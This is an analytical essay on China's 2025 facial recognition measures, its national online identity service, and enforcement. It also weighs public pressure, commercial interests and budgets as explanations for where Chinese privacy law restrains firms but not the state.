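The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules on facial recognition in August 2023. It issued the final rules jointly with the Ministry of Public Security on 21 March 2025, and they came into force on 1 June. The ministry runs the police, so one of the biggest users of the technology helped write the rules.

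Article 2 exempts research and algorithm training from the measures, so a company can ignore the duties below while it develops a facial recognition product. In a note to its translation, CSET calls this a loophole allowing apparently unrestricted use. Baker McKenzie thinks the general duties in the PIPL still apply, which seems the better reading because two ministries cannot suspend a law that the legislature passed. A developer would still need a legal ground for using people's faces, but would not have to store the face data on the device or register a large collection.

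Article 8 requires organisations to keep face data inside the device that recognises the face and not to send them over the internet. This protects people from large leaks, since a thief would have to break into each door scanner instead of one central server. The rule does not apply if the person separately consents or a law or administrative regulation provides otherwise. Organisations must also delete face data they no longer need.

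Article 9 requires an organisation to assess the effect on people before scanning anyone. The assessment covers whether the purpose and method are lawful and necessary, how the scans affect people's rights, what might happen if the data leaked, and whether the safeguards are strong enough. The organisation must keep the report for at least three years, but it writes the report itself and does not have to publish it.

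Article 10 matters most in daily life. If another method would do the same job, a face scan cannot be the only way to verify someone's identity, and anyone who refuses the scan must get a reasonable and convenient alternative. This extends the right Gu won at his front door to banks, gyms, apps and offices. The rule does not apply where "other national regulations" provide otherwise, which is looser wording than in Article 8 and may cover rules issued by a single ministry. Since 2019, China has required people to scan their faces when they buy a new SIM card, and a phone shop could probably rely on this exception to refuse a customer who objected to the scan.

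Article 13 repeats the PIPL's rule that facial recognition equipment in public places must be necessary for public security and marked with a clear sign. Nobody may install it in hotel rooms, public baths, changing rooms or toilets.

Article 15 requires any organisation that stores facial data on 100,000 people to register with the provincial cyberspace office or a higher one within 30 working days. It must submit its impact assessment and describe its purpose, rules and security measures. The measures set no fines of their own, and Article 18 refers violations to existing laws, above all the PIPL.

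The final facial recognition rules are easier on firms than the 2023 draft. According to Baker McKenzie, under the draft, organisations had to give priority to other methods wherever those worked as well. The final text lets them offer face scans first as long as people have another choice. This makes a large practical difference, because most people in a queue take the quickest option. The registration threshold rose from 10,000 faces to 100,000. The regulator also dropped a requirement that systems serving the public meet the third level of China's cybersecurity grading scheme. That requirement now appears only in a voluntary national standard. Baker McKenzie links the changes to the regulator's wish to avoid excessive restraints and leave room for innovation.

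The exceptions also make the measures easy to weaken quietly. If a ministry can issue a separate rule requiring face scans at a particular counter, nobody needs to repeal Article 10.

### One traveller, three scans

Suppose a woman moves to a Chinese city. She spends a night in a hotel, rents a flat in a gated compound, and walks past a police camera on her way there.

When a guest checks in at a hotel, a terminal compares her face with the photograph on her identity card. This is verification, so Article 10 ought to help her, since a clerk could compare the two instead. But Lee and Zhou describe local governments that made hotels scan guests with equipment connected to a police database. Hunan's rules, in force from January 2022, had hotels turn away guests who did not go through the system. The guest could argue that the exception in Article 10 covers only "national" rules, not provincial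 ones. The hotel would reply that it was fulfilling a statutory duty, which under the PIPL removes the need for her consent. Lee and Zhou find it unclear whether hotels have the legal right to process the data at all. The clerk has to deal with the local police every day and is unlikely to decide in her favour.

Her case is strongest at the compound. If the gate opens only by facial recognition, she can demand a card or a code, citing the court interpretation, the Tianjin judgment and Article 10. The manager must store her face on the gate's own device unless she separately agrees to something else. A compound of 3,000 residents is far below the registration threshold, but a company that manages forty such compounds holds 120,000 faces and has to register. Under the draft, four compounds would have been enough to require registration.

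A police camera that compares a passer-by's face with a list of wanted people is performing identification. Baker McKenzie uses this kind of camera as its example of one-to-many matching under the measures, so they apply to it, but they change almost nothing. The police do not need the passer-by's consent, because they have a statutory duty. They could not offer an alternative to someone walking down a street, and they do not have to, because Article 10 covers only verification. The camera's purpose is public security, so it satisfies Article 13 as long as there is a sign.

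The police could cite the camera regulation to justify an exception to the rule on keeping data inside the device, because this State Council decree's definition of a video system includes transmitting and storing images. The measures do not exempt the police from assessing the impact or registering a large collection, but a force that ignored these duties would face an order from its superiors instead of a fine. Police collections can also be much larger. Lee and Zhou cite an analysis of Chinese procurement documents according to which one police project in Fujian province could store more than 2.5 billion facial images at a time.

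If the software mistakes the woman for a fugitive, she will learn about the scan when an officer stops her. Otherwise, she will probably never know whether anyone kept the match.

### The state's own cameras and identity service

The camera regulation of April 2025 limits who may install cameras, but it also gives the state more information about them. Malls, schools, hospitals and stations must tell the local police the number, location and type of their cameras and how long they store footage. Operators had 90 days to register older systems. Beijing Public Security Bureau's *北京市公安局关于开展公共安全视频图像信息系统备案工作的公告* (2025), a public notice, set the city's deadline at 1 July 2025 and directed operators to a Ministry of Public Security website, although sensitive organisations could register offline. Police investigating a crime or a protest can use such a register to find the nearest camera and the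 person who runs it.

In public places, the regulation mainly protects the state. Anyone who wants to put a camera near a military zone or a state organ that handles secrets must first get the consent of that zone or organ. Residents have no similar right over a camera outside their window. The regulation forbids them to paint over its lens, and the police can fine anyone who moves or dismantles a camera and refuses to put it right.

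Article 11 of the facial recognition measures encourages organisations to check identities through state channels, including the national network identity service. Article 62 of the PIPL already required the cyberspace regulator to promote public services for proving identity online. The Ministry of Public Security and the regulator published draft rules for the national service on 26 July 2024. Nationality For All reports that a trial on 81 applications began on 6 August, while the public could still comment on the draft. Six departments issued the final rules, which came into force on 15 July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration's Measures for Administration of National Network Identity Authentication Public Services* (2025).

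A person enrols with the state service using an official identity document and receives an online number and certificate. When a website or app has to check who they are, they can give it these credentials instead of a name and identity card number. Biometric Update's *China approves cyberspace IDs as part of federated identity scheme* reports that, under the rules, a platform should not then demand further identity details in plain text, and the state service may collect only what it strictly needs for authentication.

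The new service does protect people's data from companies. China's real-name policy requires people to identify themselves to internet and phone companies, so a great many companies store their details. With the new service, a shopping app may hold only a code that is useless to a thief. But every check passes through a system that the police ministry developed, so the ministry could see which services a person signs up for, whereas before it would have had to ask each company.

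Critics worry most that the scheme will not stay voluntary. China Media Project found that the tone of official coverage implied people should enrol, and suggested that those who don't might eventually be locked out of online life. The state news agency Xinhua reported the ministry's promise that the service would not affect normal internet use. Lao Dongyan, the professor who had objected to face scans in the metro, criticised the draft in a post that has since disappeared. Biometric Update's *China censors online criticism of digital ID plan* reports that censors deleted other critical comments, so the official consultation is a poor guide to public opinion.

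CHRD and ARTICLE 19's *China's Draft Internet ID Measure Threatens to Tighten Online Censorship* (2025), a joint statement by two human rights groups, warns that the internet ID scheme would restrict free expression and access to information and obstruct the work of human rights defenders. One critic quoted in Biometric Update's *China toughens rules on private FRT while consolidating Beijing's digital rule* calls the scheme "an infrastructure of digital totalitarianism". A single credential makes it possible to shut someone out of many services at once.

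Others doubt that the police can keep the data safe. Biometric Update's *China releases draft case for national digital ID* mentions the 2022 leak of personal data from Shanghai's police. It also quotes Shen Kui, a law professor at Peking University, who sees simpler identity checks as an advantage.

How much the service adds to the state's power depends on whether people can freely refuse it. Real-name registration already lets the authorities trace an account by asking the platform, so for someone who has posted a forbidden comment, the new service mainly makes tracing faster. The ability to cut a person off everywhere would be new. The published rules leave the service optional, but whether people can refuse it in practice will depend on how many platforms keep accepting other ways of verifying identity.

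### Enforcement

Regulators routinely enforce the data rules against firms. In March 2025 four bodies, including the cyberspace regulator and the police ministry, began a joint campaign on personal information. The law firm Bird & Bird's review of the year, *China Data Protection and Cybersecurity*, reports that national and local authorities cited nearly 4,000 apps, mini-programs (small apps that run inside a larger one) and software development kits for violations. Typical violations were collecting too much data, demanding too many permissions or forcing targeted content on users. State-owned companies were among those named. Regulators usually interview the company, then set a deadline, and have the app removed from app stores if it still does not comply. Many local campaigns also examined facial recognition in public places.

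Firms that already held facial data on at least 100,000 people when the measures came into force had until 14 July 2025 to register. Cyberspace offices across the country published instructions, and Guo and Guo (2025) write in *Practical Guidelines for Facial Recognition Filing in China* that they have helped several companies through their first filings. Regulators have also made firms do more of the checking themselves. Since May 2025 the rules have required compliance audits, and organisations that handle children's data must now send the regulator an audit report by 31 January each year.

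The largest penalty came much earlier, in July 2022, when the cyberspace regulator fined the ride-hailing company Didi 8.026 billion yuan (about US$1.2 billion), more than 4 per cent of its revenue for the previous year. It also fined Didi's chairman and its president one million yuan each. The regulator accused Didi of 16 violations, including illegally collecting 107 million items of passengers' facial recognition data. It relied on the cybersecurity and data security laws as well as the PIPL, and it accused the company of endangering national security. The investigation had begun days after Didi listed its shares in New York, so the fine is a poor guide to what an ordinary firm risks for scanning faces. Court cases have involved much smaller sums, such as the 1,038 yuan that Guo received and the 6,200 yuan for Gu's lawyer.

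Action against a state body is much harder to find. The nearest case is in Henan, where officials were punished for turning bank depositors' health codes red. The PIPL was already in force, but Lee and Zhou note that the authorities cited the law on disciplining public officials and the party's disciplinary rules instead. The punishments may deter other officials from embarrassing their superiors, but the depositors got no ruling that the state had broken the data law and no compensation.

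## Public pressure: how discontent becomes a rule

China's data rules tightly restrict firms but barely restrict the police. In *Authoritarian Privacy* (2024), the legal scholar Mark Jia attributes both facts to the central government's desire for public acceptance. He argues that it passed privacy laws mainly to win that acceptance by protecting people from abuses they resented, a strategy called popular legitimation. The laws leave the central government's own surveillance alone and may make people more willing to tolerate it. If Jia is right, public anger can produce real restraint, but that restraint may also help the regime last.

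### From data theft to privacy law

China went online fast, and many people got a smartphone without ever having owned a computer. For years the government let technology firms collect almost any data they liked. Meanwhile, state offices put records online and built camera networks. A large black market in personal data grew up around this, and in a 2016 survey 84 per cent of respondents said they had suffered some form of data theft.

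Scandals then gave people something specific to be angry about. In the summer of 2016, Xu Yuyu, an 18-year-old from Shandong province, was about to start college. A scammer who had obtained her personal details tricked her out of the tuition money that her father, a day labourer, had scraped together. She died of a heart attack when she learned she had been cheated. The story spread widely, and the head of the university she would have attended publicly called for a data protection law.

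In 2018 Robin Li, a co-founder of the search company Baidu, said Chinese people were more willing than others to trade privacy for convenience, and drew thousands of furious replies. In 2019 users of Zao, an app that put their faces into film scenes, found that its terms gave it permanent rights to their pictures. In 2020 journalists found vendors selling face data online for as little as half a yuan (a few US cents) per person.

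The party treated this anger as a threat to order. In 2013, the police ministry, the top court and the top prosecutors had already called for tougher action on data crime to "safeguard social harmony and stability". A notice about the 2021 holidays from the central offices of the party and the State Council listed violations of citizens' personal information among the risks to social stability. Jia argues that the party is concerned because ruling by force alone costs too much in the long run, and a government without elections has to find public support elsewhere.

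The centre found some of it by presenting itself as a guardian. Officially, it blames criminals, greedy firms and careless local governments, but never itself. Beijing has long taken similar credit for protecting people from unsafe food and pollution.

Jia suggests two ways in which privacy laws could also protect state surveillance. Punishing data thieves could draw attention away from the years in which the government let data collection run unchecked. And people who see both privacy laws and police cameras have to reconcile the two, so the more often they hear that the state protects their privacy, the more likely they are to decide that the cameras protect them too.

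### Weighing the evidence

Jia accepts that economic growth, foreign influence and national security all played a part in China's privacy laws, but doubts that they explain enough. China's share of the world online shopping market grew from under 1 per cent to over 40 per cent while privacy protection was weak, so distrust did little to hold it back. Officials began drafting a privacy law in the early 2000s, before the leadership spoke of data as a strategic resource. And most prosecutions concern ordinary theft unrelated to foreign spies.

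Jia's evidence for the popular motive is largely how the party describes its own laws. Xi Jinping's report to the 2022 party congress mentions personal information only once, alongside workplace, food and drug safety rather than trade or industry. An article on the legislature's website compares the PIPL to a sword drawn on the people's behalf. When state media cover a scandal, they typically sympathise with the victims, name the culprit, and end by recommending the law as the remedy.

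These documents show how the leadership wants people to see the law, but not necessarily why it passed it. Articles written for the public would probably stress protection whatever the real motive, since few citizens would like a law meant to attract foreign data. The minutes of the meetings that approved the PIPL would be much better evidence, but the party does not publish them.

The timing of official responses is harder to stage. After Xu's death, the top court and prosecutors issued new guidance on data crimes, which a prosecutor later called decisive in convicting the people who had cheated her. Within days of the uproar over Zao, the industry ministry summoned the app's representatives and ordered changes. The top court responded to complaints about housing compounds during the pandemic with a rule that residents can refuse a face scan at their own gate. Complaints have repeatedly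 come shortly before rules that address them, so it is reasonable to think that the complaints influence the rules.

But anger cannot be the whole cause. In a 2006 media survey, 74 per cent of respondents already wanted stricter privacy laws, and the PIPL took another fifteen years. Jia would reply that the scandals got worse as more of life moved online. They did, but by then the firms collecting the data had also grown powerful enough to worry the leadership for other reasons.

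It would count against Jia's account if the public were indifferent to privacy, if new rules followed trade deadlines more closely than scandals, or if regulators focused on politically sensitive data and ignored everyday theft. The fine on the ride-hailing company Didi fits the account worst, since the regulator began with national security and ended with a long list of privacy violations. Jia concedes that privacy was overstated as a reason for punishing Didi, but argues that the violations probably alarmed officials, who found that the company had taken nearly 12 million screenshots from users' photo albums.

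### What people say about face recognition

Surveys give some idea of whether the public cares. For *Between security and convenience*, Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel (2021) questioned 6,633 people online in China, Germany, Britain and the United States in August and September 2019. They recruited people through more than a hundred apps and mobile websites, offered small rewards, and weighted the answers to match each country's internet users by age, sex and region. After they excluded the 8 per cent who had never heard of facial recognition, 1,628 respondents remained in China.

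Chinese respondents were the most favourable towards the technology in general, but their answers changed sharply when the question was who should run it.

| Share accepting facial recognition | China | Britain | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In general | 67% | 50% | 48% | 38% |
| Run by private companies | 17% | 20% | 30% | 15% |
| Run by the central government | 60% | 47% | 35% | 37% |

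The 17 per cent figure measures only acceptance of companies operating facial recognition on their own. Among Chinese respondents, 53 per cent accepted partnerships between companies and the state, and 71 per cent accepted facial recognition for private purposes such as unlocking a phone. Kostka and colleagues think few people understand how these systems work, since private companies supply almost all the technology for state surveillance.

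This pattern of opinion would make Jia's strategy worthwhile. When people distrust companies and trust Beijing, a law that disciplines companies on Beijing's authority is popular, and Beijing gives up little by passing it. An earlier Chinese survey of 6,100 people also suggests demand for rules, with 83 per cent wanting more control over their data and 75 per cent wanting the option of a traditional identity check instead of a face scan.

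The survey was anonymous, but people in China have reason to doubt such promises, and Kostka and colleagues warn that some respondents there may have hidden their real views for fear of reprisals. Criticising a company is fairly safe, and state television does it every year, so the 17 per cent is probably near the truth. Criticising the central government is riskier, so the 60 per cent is probably too high.

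If a fifth of the Chinese respondents who said they accepted central government systems were hiding their disapproval, the true acceptance rate would be 48 per cent, about the same as in Britain. More than seven in ten of that group would have had to lie for Chinese people to trust the central government no more than they trust companies. That seems unlikely in an anonymous questionnaire about a technology most of them used on their phones. Some Chinese respondents also voiced unease, and those who expected facial recognition to increase surveillance were less likely to accept it.

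Later work looked more closely at the state's own use. *Under big brother's watchful eye* (Kostka and colleagues, 2022) combined an online survey with interviews and again found that acceptance of official use differed among the four countries. *Digital doubters in different political and cultural contexts* (Kostka, 2023) examined facial recognition, contact tracing apps and China's social credit system, a set of schemes for rating trustworthiness. It found that earlier studies had overlooked a small but significant group who doubted these technologies. Averages can hide such people, and a few thousand determined critics may be enough to start an online uproar.

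### How officials hear about anger

Without competitive elections, Chinese leaders have to learn about discontent in other ways. They watch for sudden outbursts on social media, and they invite comments on draft laws and tips about corruption through official websites. Since a 2007 decree on open government, most counties have also had websites where residents can post questions and complaints. Staff usually send the county's top two officials regular summaries of the complaints, often weekly.

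Chen, Pan and Xu (2016), in *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, tested what makes county officials reply to citizens online. They found forums for 2,227 of China's 2,869 counties and managed to post a message on 2,103 of them. In each message, an invented man asked the county for help, saying that he and his wife had lost their jobs, that they had a sick mother and a son at school to support, and that a neighbourhood committee had refused them the state's minimum income benefit.

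The researchers randomly assigned each county one of four messages. The basic message contained only the request. In the second, the man added that others nearby had the same problem and that, if the county could not help, they would decide together what to do. In the third, he said he would have to report the matter to higher officials. In the fourth, he described himself as a loyal, long-standing party member. The researchers checked for answers after 10 and 20 working days.

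Counties answered 32 per cent of the basic messages. Hinting at collective action raised the rate by 10 percentage points and threatening to go to higher officials raised it by 8, a difference too small to be meaningful. Claiming party loyalty added 4 points, which could have been chance. Counties answered 21 per cent of the basic messages publicly, and hinting at collective action raised that rate by 10 points as well.

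So local officials react about as strongly to the prospect of trouble from the public as to the prospect of trouble from their superiors. The two pressures can work together, because superiors punish local officials for protests, among other things. This fits Jia's account of how a scandal moves through the system. In 2021, for example, the state broadcaster's annual consumer programme exposed shops that scanned customers' faces illegally, and Shenzhen's legislature promptly called for lawsuits to protect personal information.

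The experiment does not directly show how discontent becomes a rule. The researchers counted any reply as a response, even a request for more details, and did not test whether anyone got the benefit. They asked about welfare, a safe subject, rather than cameras. About 58 per cent of the messages that threatened collective action went unanswered. The experiment also tested how county officials treat petitioners, whereas the PIPL was written in Beijing.

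The government also controls what appears on these forums. Fewer than 5 per cent displayed the researchers' post immediately, because nearly all reviewed messages first. Officials can therefore read a complaint without letting others rally around it. Censorship on social media is cruder because it teaches people not to complain at all, so the leadership hears less about the subjects it censors most.

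### Two local scores that met with an uproar

In 2020 two rich cities in eastern China tried to build permanent systems on top of the pandemic health code. Hangzhou went first, on 22 May, when its health commission presented a plan for a code that would rate residents' health at all times with a colour and a score out of 100. According to TechNode's *Hangzhou proposes more expansive health code system* (2020), the inputs included exercise, smoking, drinking and sleep, and companies would get scores too. In the official mock-up, a resident who scored 88 had a turquoise code and ranked 2,880th out of 13.6 million people, about three million more than lived in the city.

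By Tuesday the plan was national news. Thousands of people criticised it on Weibo, and one asked "why would you want to collect information and build a leader board?", according to NDTV's *As Chinese authorities expand use of health tracking apps, privacy concerns grow*. This was awkward for Hangzhou because the national legislature was about to pass a civil code with new privacy rights, which it did on 28 May. Even the party-run tabloid Global Times covered the objections, in *New health code raises privacy concerns* (2020).

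The South China Morning Post noted that officials had called the plan a "design idea" and had not made clear whether they meant to enforce it. There seems to be no public record that the city launched the score or formally withdrew it. The national plan for a multifunctional health code kept the broader ambition in a milder form.

Suzhou, a city of ten million near Shanghai, got further. Its "civility code" appeared in the city's official app in early September 2020. AlgorithmWatch's *Suzhou introduced a new social scoring system, but it was too Orwellian* (2020) dates the launch to Thursday 3 September, while Sixth Tone's *Suzhou Backtracks on 'Civility Code' for Monitoring Residents* reports that the city announced it that Friday. Residents started with 1,000 points, lost some for traffic offences and gained some for volunteering. The city planned to add rubbish sorting and dining habits.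 High scorers could expect perks such as cheaper bus fares and film tickets.

The police department's social media account said the score could also serve as a "reference" for future warnings or punishment. Critics on Weibo objected that nobody could measure civility and that the state should not enforce private morals. One lawyer compared the code with the "good citizen certificate" that the Japanese army issued in occupied China.

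Suzhou ended the trial after three days but presented this as a postponement. On Sunday 6 September the authorities said the system was still in development and participation would be voluntary. Liu Weiwen, a deputy director of the city office in charge, blamed "slight misunderstandings" and told Sixth Tone that the city would introduce the code when it was ready. *Suzhou to modify its civility program* (Cang, 2020) likewise reported that the city would revise the scoring before using it widely.

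Criticism stopped a practice that Suzhou could have continued, so the case counts as a restraint. But only about 5,000 people in one district had registered, and the city kept the app, the health code and the records behind them. Dropping the score embarrassed officials somewhat but did them little other harm. Trying again may also be easy, since people get used to such systems. A resident who worried about abuse told Sixth Tone that she would probably sign up anyway, for convenience.

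The national press did not defend Suzhou. A commentary in the state-run China Daily treated the code's "quick demise" as a sign that people increasingly fear intrusion into their private lives. Jia's account would predict this, because criticising a city's clumsy scheme lets the central government side with the public without losing anything itself.

### Where the pressure stops

Public pressure has done much less to limit the centre. In August 2023 Jia searched China's national database of court decisions for cases mentioning the PIPL and found 165. Of these, 83 were criminal, 50 were civil, and only one was administrative, the category for suits against government bodies. The database is incomplete, so the exact numbers are unreliable, but the imbalance is very large.

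The state sometimes disciplines its own offices, usually for carelessness. Prosecutors in Jiangxi province made a county farm bureau take down a web page that showed the bank accounts, addresses and identity numbers of more than a thousand farmers. Courts are much less helpful when a citizen's complaint conflicts with a state purpose. A court in Shandong province refused to make a pharmacy delete a customer's data because local pandemic rules required the pharmacy to keep it.

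The best example of popular anger limiting the police dates from 2019. Regulations in Gansu and Inner Mongolia allowed traffic police to search drivers' phone records after an accident to check whether they had been using the phone while driving. Drivers complained online about such searches. A legal office of the national legislature found that the rules violated citizens' freedom and privacy of correspondence, and both regions repealed them. This was a real limit on police power, but the national legislature imposed it on two regional legislatures, and the power mattered little to state security.

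Critics of the national online identity service warned, as critics of Suzhou's scheme had, that a voluntary system would become compulsory. Censors deleted many of their comments, and the service went ahead. The schemes differ in other ways, since the identity service has practical benefits and doesn't score people. Still, the contrast is what one would expect if the central government responds more readily to complaints about others' schemes than about its own.

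The case of Lao Dongyan, the law professor who objected to face scans in Beijing's metro, shows the same limit from a citizen's side. When she wrote to her neighbourhood committee about face scans at her housing compound, it agreed to make them optional. But she had also written that she worried more about public authorities misusing her data than about companies doing so. A state that seeks popular legitimacy by protecting people's data has no good answer to that complaint, because the complaint is about the state itself.

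China's central government may yield to public pressure when it can no longer blame lower-level officials. It dropped zero-COVID within days of the White Paper protests, in which some protesters blamed Xi himself, though an outbreak and empty local budgets also gave it reason to do so. The episode suggests that public anger can change central policy, but only when it is far greater than the anger in an online uproar.

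### Are the laws only for show?

Some observers go further than Jia and think Chinese privacy law is mainly for show. They can point to the wide exceptions for the state, the highly publicized enforcement campaigns, and the official collections of model cases in which the victims nearly always win. When regulators turned on the big technology firms from late 2020, many commentators treated the privacy charges as a pretext for bringing the firms under control.

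Jia replies that the laws are widely used in ordinary cases. From 2019 to 2022 prosecutors charged more than 28,000 people with violating citizens' personal information. In the year after the Zao scandal, the industry ministry claimed to have tested over 80,000 apps and ordered changes to the practices of 8,000. In the ten model cases published by Hangzhou's specialist internet court, only half the plaintiffs won, an odd result to publicize if the purpose is propaganda alone.

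These figures come from the state, and officials have an interest in reporting large ones. But the reply is persuasive about firms and criminals, because the display would not work for long without results. A family that loses its savings to a scammer knows whether the police did anything. Enforcement has also continued past the initial publicity. In 2025, four years after the legislature passed the PIPL, regulators were still publicly naming apps that broke the rules.

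The sceptics are mostly right about the state's own surveillance, and Jia hardly disagrees. It is still unclear whether the laws make people more tolerant of that surveillance. Kostka and colleagues did their survey two years before the PIPL came into force, and 60 per cent of their Chinese respondents already accepted facial recognition run by the central government, so the law cannot have created that acceptance. The law may have helped to preserve it, but showing that would take comparable surveys from before and after 2021.

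## Commercial interests and the cost of surveillance

Public anger may explain why China's leaders discipline firms that misuse data, but governments also want economic growth. A regime might limit surveillance because it hurts business or costs too much.

One version of this explanation is that a government that wants a larger digital economy has reason to protect customers' privacy, because people who expect an app to leak their details may stop using it. If that is the motive, privacy rules should appear when distrust is holding back online trade, and they should apply to the firms people buy from, which should broadly welcome them.

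In another version of the commercial explanation, the pressure comes from exporters and foreign investors, who send data across borders every day and need to know in advance what the law allows. If they influence policy, the rules should resemble those of trading partners, and the government should make concessions when foreign firms complain or investment weakens.

Surveillance is also expensive, and in China indebted local governments buy most of the equipment. Their purchases should fall when their budgets shrink and rise again when budgets recover or equipment gets cheaper. But cost leads to restraint only when officials could afford the equipment and choose to spend the money on something else.

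### Do customers need privacy laws?

China's leaders want data to contribute to growth. In 2020 the party and the State Council listed data as a factor of production alongside land, labour and capital. The five-year plan for digital development published in December 2021 calls several times for better privacy protection, but Jia notes that it does so only in passing, in lists with other goals.

Online shopping boomed before most of the data laws existed, which counts against the trust explanation, but trust may matter more in a mature market. Someone buying a cheap phone case risks little, while a firm that offers payment by face must persuade people to hand over much more sensitive data. Few of the Chinese respondents surveyed by Kostka and colleagues accepted facial recognition run by companies alone, so firms selling such services did have a problem with public acceptance.

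Yet big firms do not seem to have wanted a law to solve it. Jia cites several articles in which Tencent's research centre argued that strict data protection had hurt European businesses. Zhang Xinbao, a scholar who advised the government on data protection, said that the PIPL's largest effect on those who handle data was the high cost of complying. These complaints make it unlikely that business was behind the PIPL, but they do not prove that the law was bad for business, because a firm can resent the law's demands and still gain when the law makes its whole industry more trustworthy.

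The crackdown on technology firms fits the trust explanation even less well. It began after Jack Ma, who controlled the payment company Ant Group, criticised financial regulators in 2020, and it cost the sector about $1 trillion. Privacy law caused only part of that loss, since the firms also faced other charges. But a government that cared mainly about growth would probably have been gentler.

Angela Zhang, the law professor who doubted that anyone would enforce the rules on health code data, thinks the PIPL may help the largest firms. Writing for Project Syndicate just after the law passed, she argued that they have the money and lawyers to comply, while smaller rivals may not. The law also lets customers move their data between platforms, which should make switching easier, but a small firm may be unable to afford the transfers. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, grew by using data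 to work out what people wanted to see. Zhang argues that under stricter rules it could never have gathered enough data to challenge the established firms.

This argument is about who benefits, and a firm can benefit from a law it never wanted. Regulators have also since eased the burden on smaller firms. The final facial recognition measures raised the registration threshold, so a gym chain holding the faces of 50,000 members does not have to register, while a bank with millions of faces does. The regulator was trying to leave room for innovation, so commercial interests seem to have shaped this rule and weakened it.

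Angela Zhang also describes firms restraining the state. China's central bank wanted technology companies' online data for a national credit database, and companies such as Ant resisted, citing their customers' privacy. After regulators suspended Ant's stock market listing, the bank had a much stronger position and pressed ahead. Whatever the firms' motives, their resistance made it harder for the state to build another database on its citizens, but it worked only while the central government tolerated it.

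### Data that has to cross borders

The trade explanation does better, but only on a narrow question. In July 2022, the cyberspace regulator issued measures requiring many firms to pass a government security assessment before sending personal data abroad. The regulator said at the time that this applied to any firm that had exported the data of 100,000 people, or the sensitive data of 10,000, since the start of the previous year. A firm that handled the data of more than a million people needed an assessment even if it exported very little.

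In September 2023 the regulator proposed relaxing these rules, and on 22 March 2024 it issued the final version, which took effect the same day. Inside Privacy's *China Eases Restrictions on Cross-Border Data Flows* (2024) describes the changes as mainly exemptions. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-border Data Flows* (2024) exempt firms from the export procedures when they need to send data to fulfil a customer's contract, manage their own staff or deal with an emergency. Most firms that export the non-sensitive data of fewer than 100,000 people in a year are also exempt.

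A foreign hotel group that sends the booking details of 200,000 Chinese guests to its head office each year would have needed a security assessment under the 2022 measures. It now needs none, because the exemption for contracts covers hotel reservations. If it also sends those guests' email addresses abroad for marketing, it has to sign a standard contract with the recipient or obtain certification. An assessment is required only at a million people, or at 10,000 if the data are sensitive.

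The provisions also made the rules more predictable. Firms had needed an assessment to export "important data", but they may now assume their data are not important unless the authorities have said so. Free trade zones may publish "negative lists" of data that still need clearance and let firms export the rest without it. The Chinese law firm Han Kun linked the changes to other new policies meant to make business easier for foreign investors. Beijing's city government has since gone further, promising firms a transparent, stable and predictable system in its 2026 plan.

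This is what the trade explanation predicts, but it has little to do with surveillance. The export rules limited where firms could send data. When a hotel group sends a copy abroad, the original stays in China, where the police can still demand it.

Trade explains the PIPL itself less well, because the PIPL helped set up the export controls. The law borrows heavily from the European Union's data protection regulation, and Jia accepts that it might help Chinese firms attract data from abroad by reassuring foreign partners. But a foreign government wary of sending data to China would probably worry most about police access, and the PIPL offers very little reassurance about that.

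### The filter that stayed off home computers

In 2009 objections from business helped stop a plan to put state software on almost every new computer in China. On 19 May the industry ministry ordered that computers sold after 1 July come with Green Dam-Youth Escort, a program that blocked websites. People in China had bought nearly 40 million computers the year before. CECC's *Chinese Government Requires Censorship Software To Accompany Computers Sold After July 1* (2009), an analysis by a US government commission on China, describes the dispute in detail.

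The ministry said it wanted to protect children from pornography. Researchers who tested the program found that it also blocked political and religious content and could suddenly close a word processor if someone typed text it prohibited. It was mainly a censorship tool, but they found that its operators could modify it to monitor people's browsing and private messages. Its flaws also exposed users to hackers.

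The order drew objections soon after news of it broke on 8 June. In surveys by four popular Chinese web portals, more than four in five respondents said they would not use the program or would remove it. Two legal scholars wrote to the State Council that it threatened freedom of expression, and others called for an internet boycott on 1 July. In mid-June, 19 trade associations from the United States, Europe, Japan and Canada asked the ministry to reconsider. On 24 June, according to USTR (2009), the US trade agency, two senior American officials wrote to their Chinese counterparts that the order raised concerns under World Trade Organization rules. One of them called it "a serious barrier to trade".

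On 30 June, a day before the deadline, the ministry postponed the requirement. On 13 August the minister, Li Yizhong, said the government would respect consumers' freedom of choice. He said the idea that every new computer had to have the program was "a misunderstanding" caused by badly written rules, according to the Mail & Guardian's *China drops Green Dam web-filtering system* (2009).

The ministry gave a purely commercial reason for the delay. CECC's *Chinese Government Delays Pre-Installation of Censorship Software on Computers Sold in China* (2009) quotes a spokesperson as saying that companies had complained of a heavy workload and too little time. This was the least embarrassing reason to give, because it implied that the policy was sound. In a cable to Washington, *China Officially "Uninstalls" Green Dam Internet Censoring Software Requirements* (2009), the US Embassy in Beijing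 credited industry, the public and foreign governments. All three had objected within about two weeks, so we cannot tell from the timing which mattered most.

Business had unusual leverage here because the ministry needed manufacturers to load the program onto every machine, and two American companies, Hewlett-Packard and Dell, sold more than a fifth of China's computers. By contrast, a police force that wants street cameras needs only one willing supplier. The industry was divided even over Green Dam, since Lenovo, the market leader, and the Taiwanese company Acer had already begun to comply.

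The state gave up little, since it could still block websites on the network itself and the order still applied to schools and internet cafés. By October, though, some of these schools and cafés had removed the program or never installed it, according to the OpenNet Initiative's *Green Dam Enforcement Watered Down* (2009). The government could not have quietly brought back the rule for home computers, because every manufacturer would have known, but a Dell manager told the embassy that it might return within six months.

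### What shrinking budgets change

China built most of its camera network while its property market was booming. Government orders for surveillance equipment and services rose by nearly 1,900 per cent between 2010 and 2019, according to ChinaFile figures in McGregor's *The world's largest surveillance system is growing—and so is the backlash* (2020). The property market crashed in 2021. Land sales and property taxes fell from 36 per cent of local governments' revenue to 13 per cent in five years, according to S&P figures in Caixin's *China's Local Fiscal Recovery Hides Scramble to Plug Budget Holes* (2026). By February 2026, 18 of the 31 provincial-level regions had lowered their targets for revenue growth, according to Caixin's *Over Half of China's Provinces Cut Revenue Targets* (2026).

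Spending on surveillance seems to have fallen too. Olcott (2026) examined 12 recent tenders for the Financial Times investigation *China overhauls world's biggest surveillance network with advanced AI* and found budgets of roughly one million to ten million yuan per district (about $150,000 to $1.5 million). Analysts estimate that the first generation of equipment, from the mid-2010s, cost 300 billion yuan. If each of China's roughly 2,900 counties and districts spent ten million, the total would be 29 billion, about a tenth of that estimate. The comparison is rough, since 12 tenders are a small sample and a district may issue several. According to ChinaFile's *Budgeting for Surveillance*, nobody can reconstruct the total cost, because so many offices buy equipment and the state withholds so much information.

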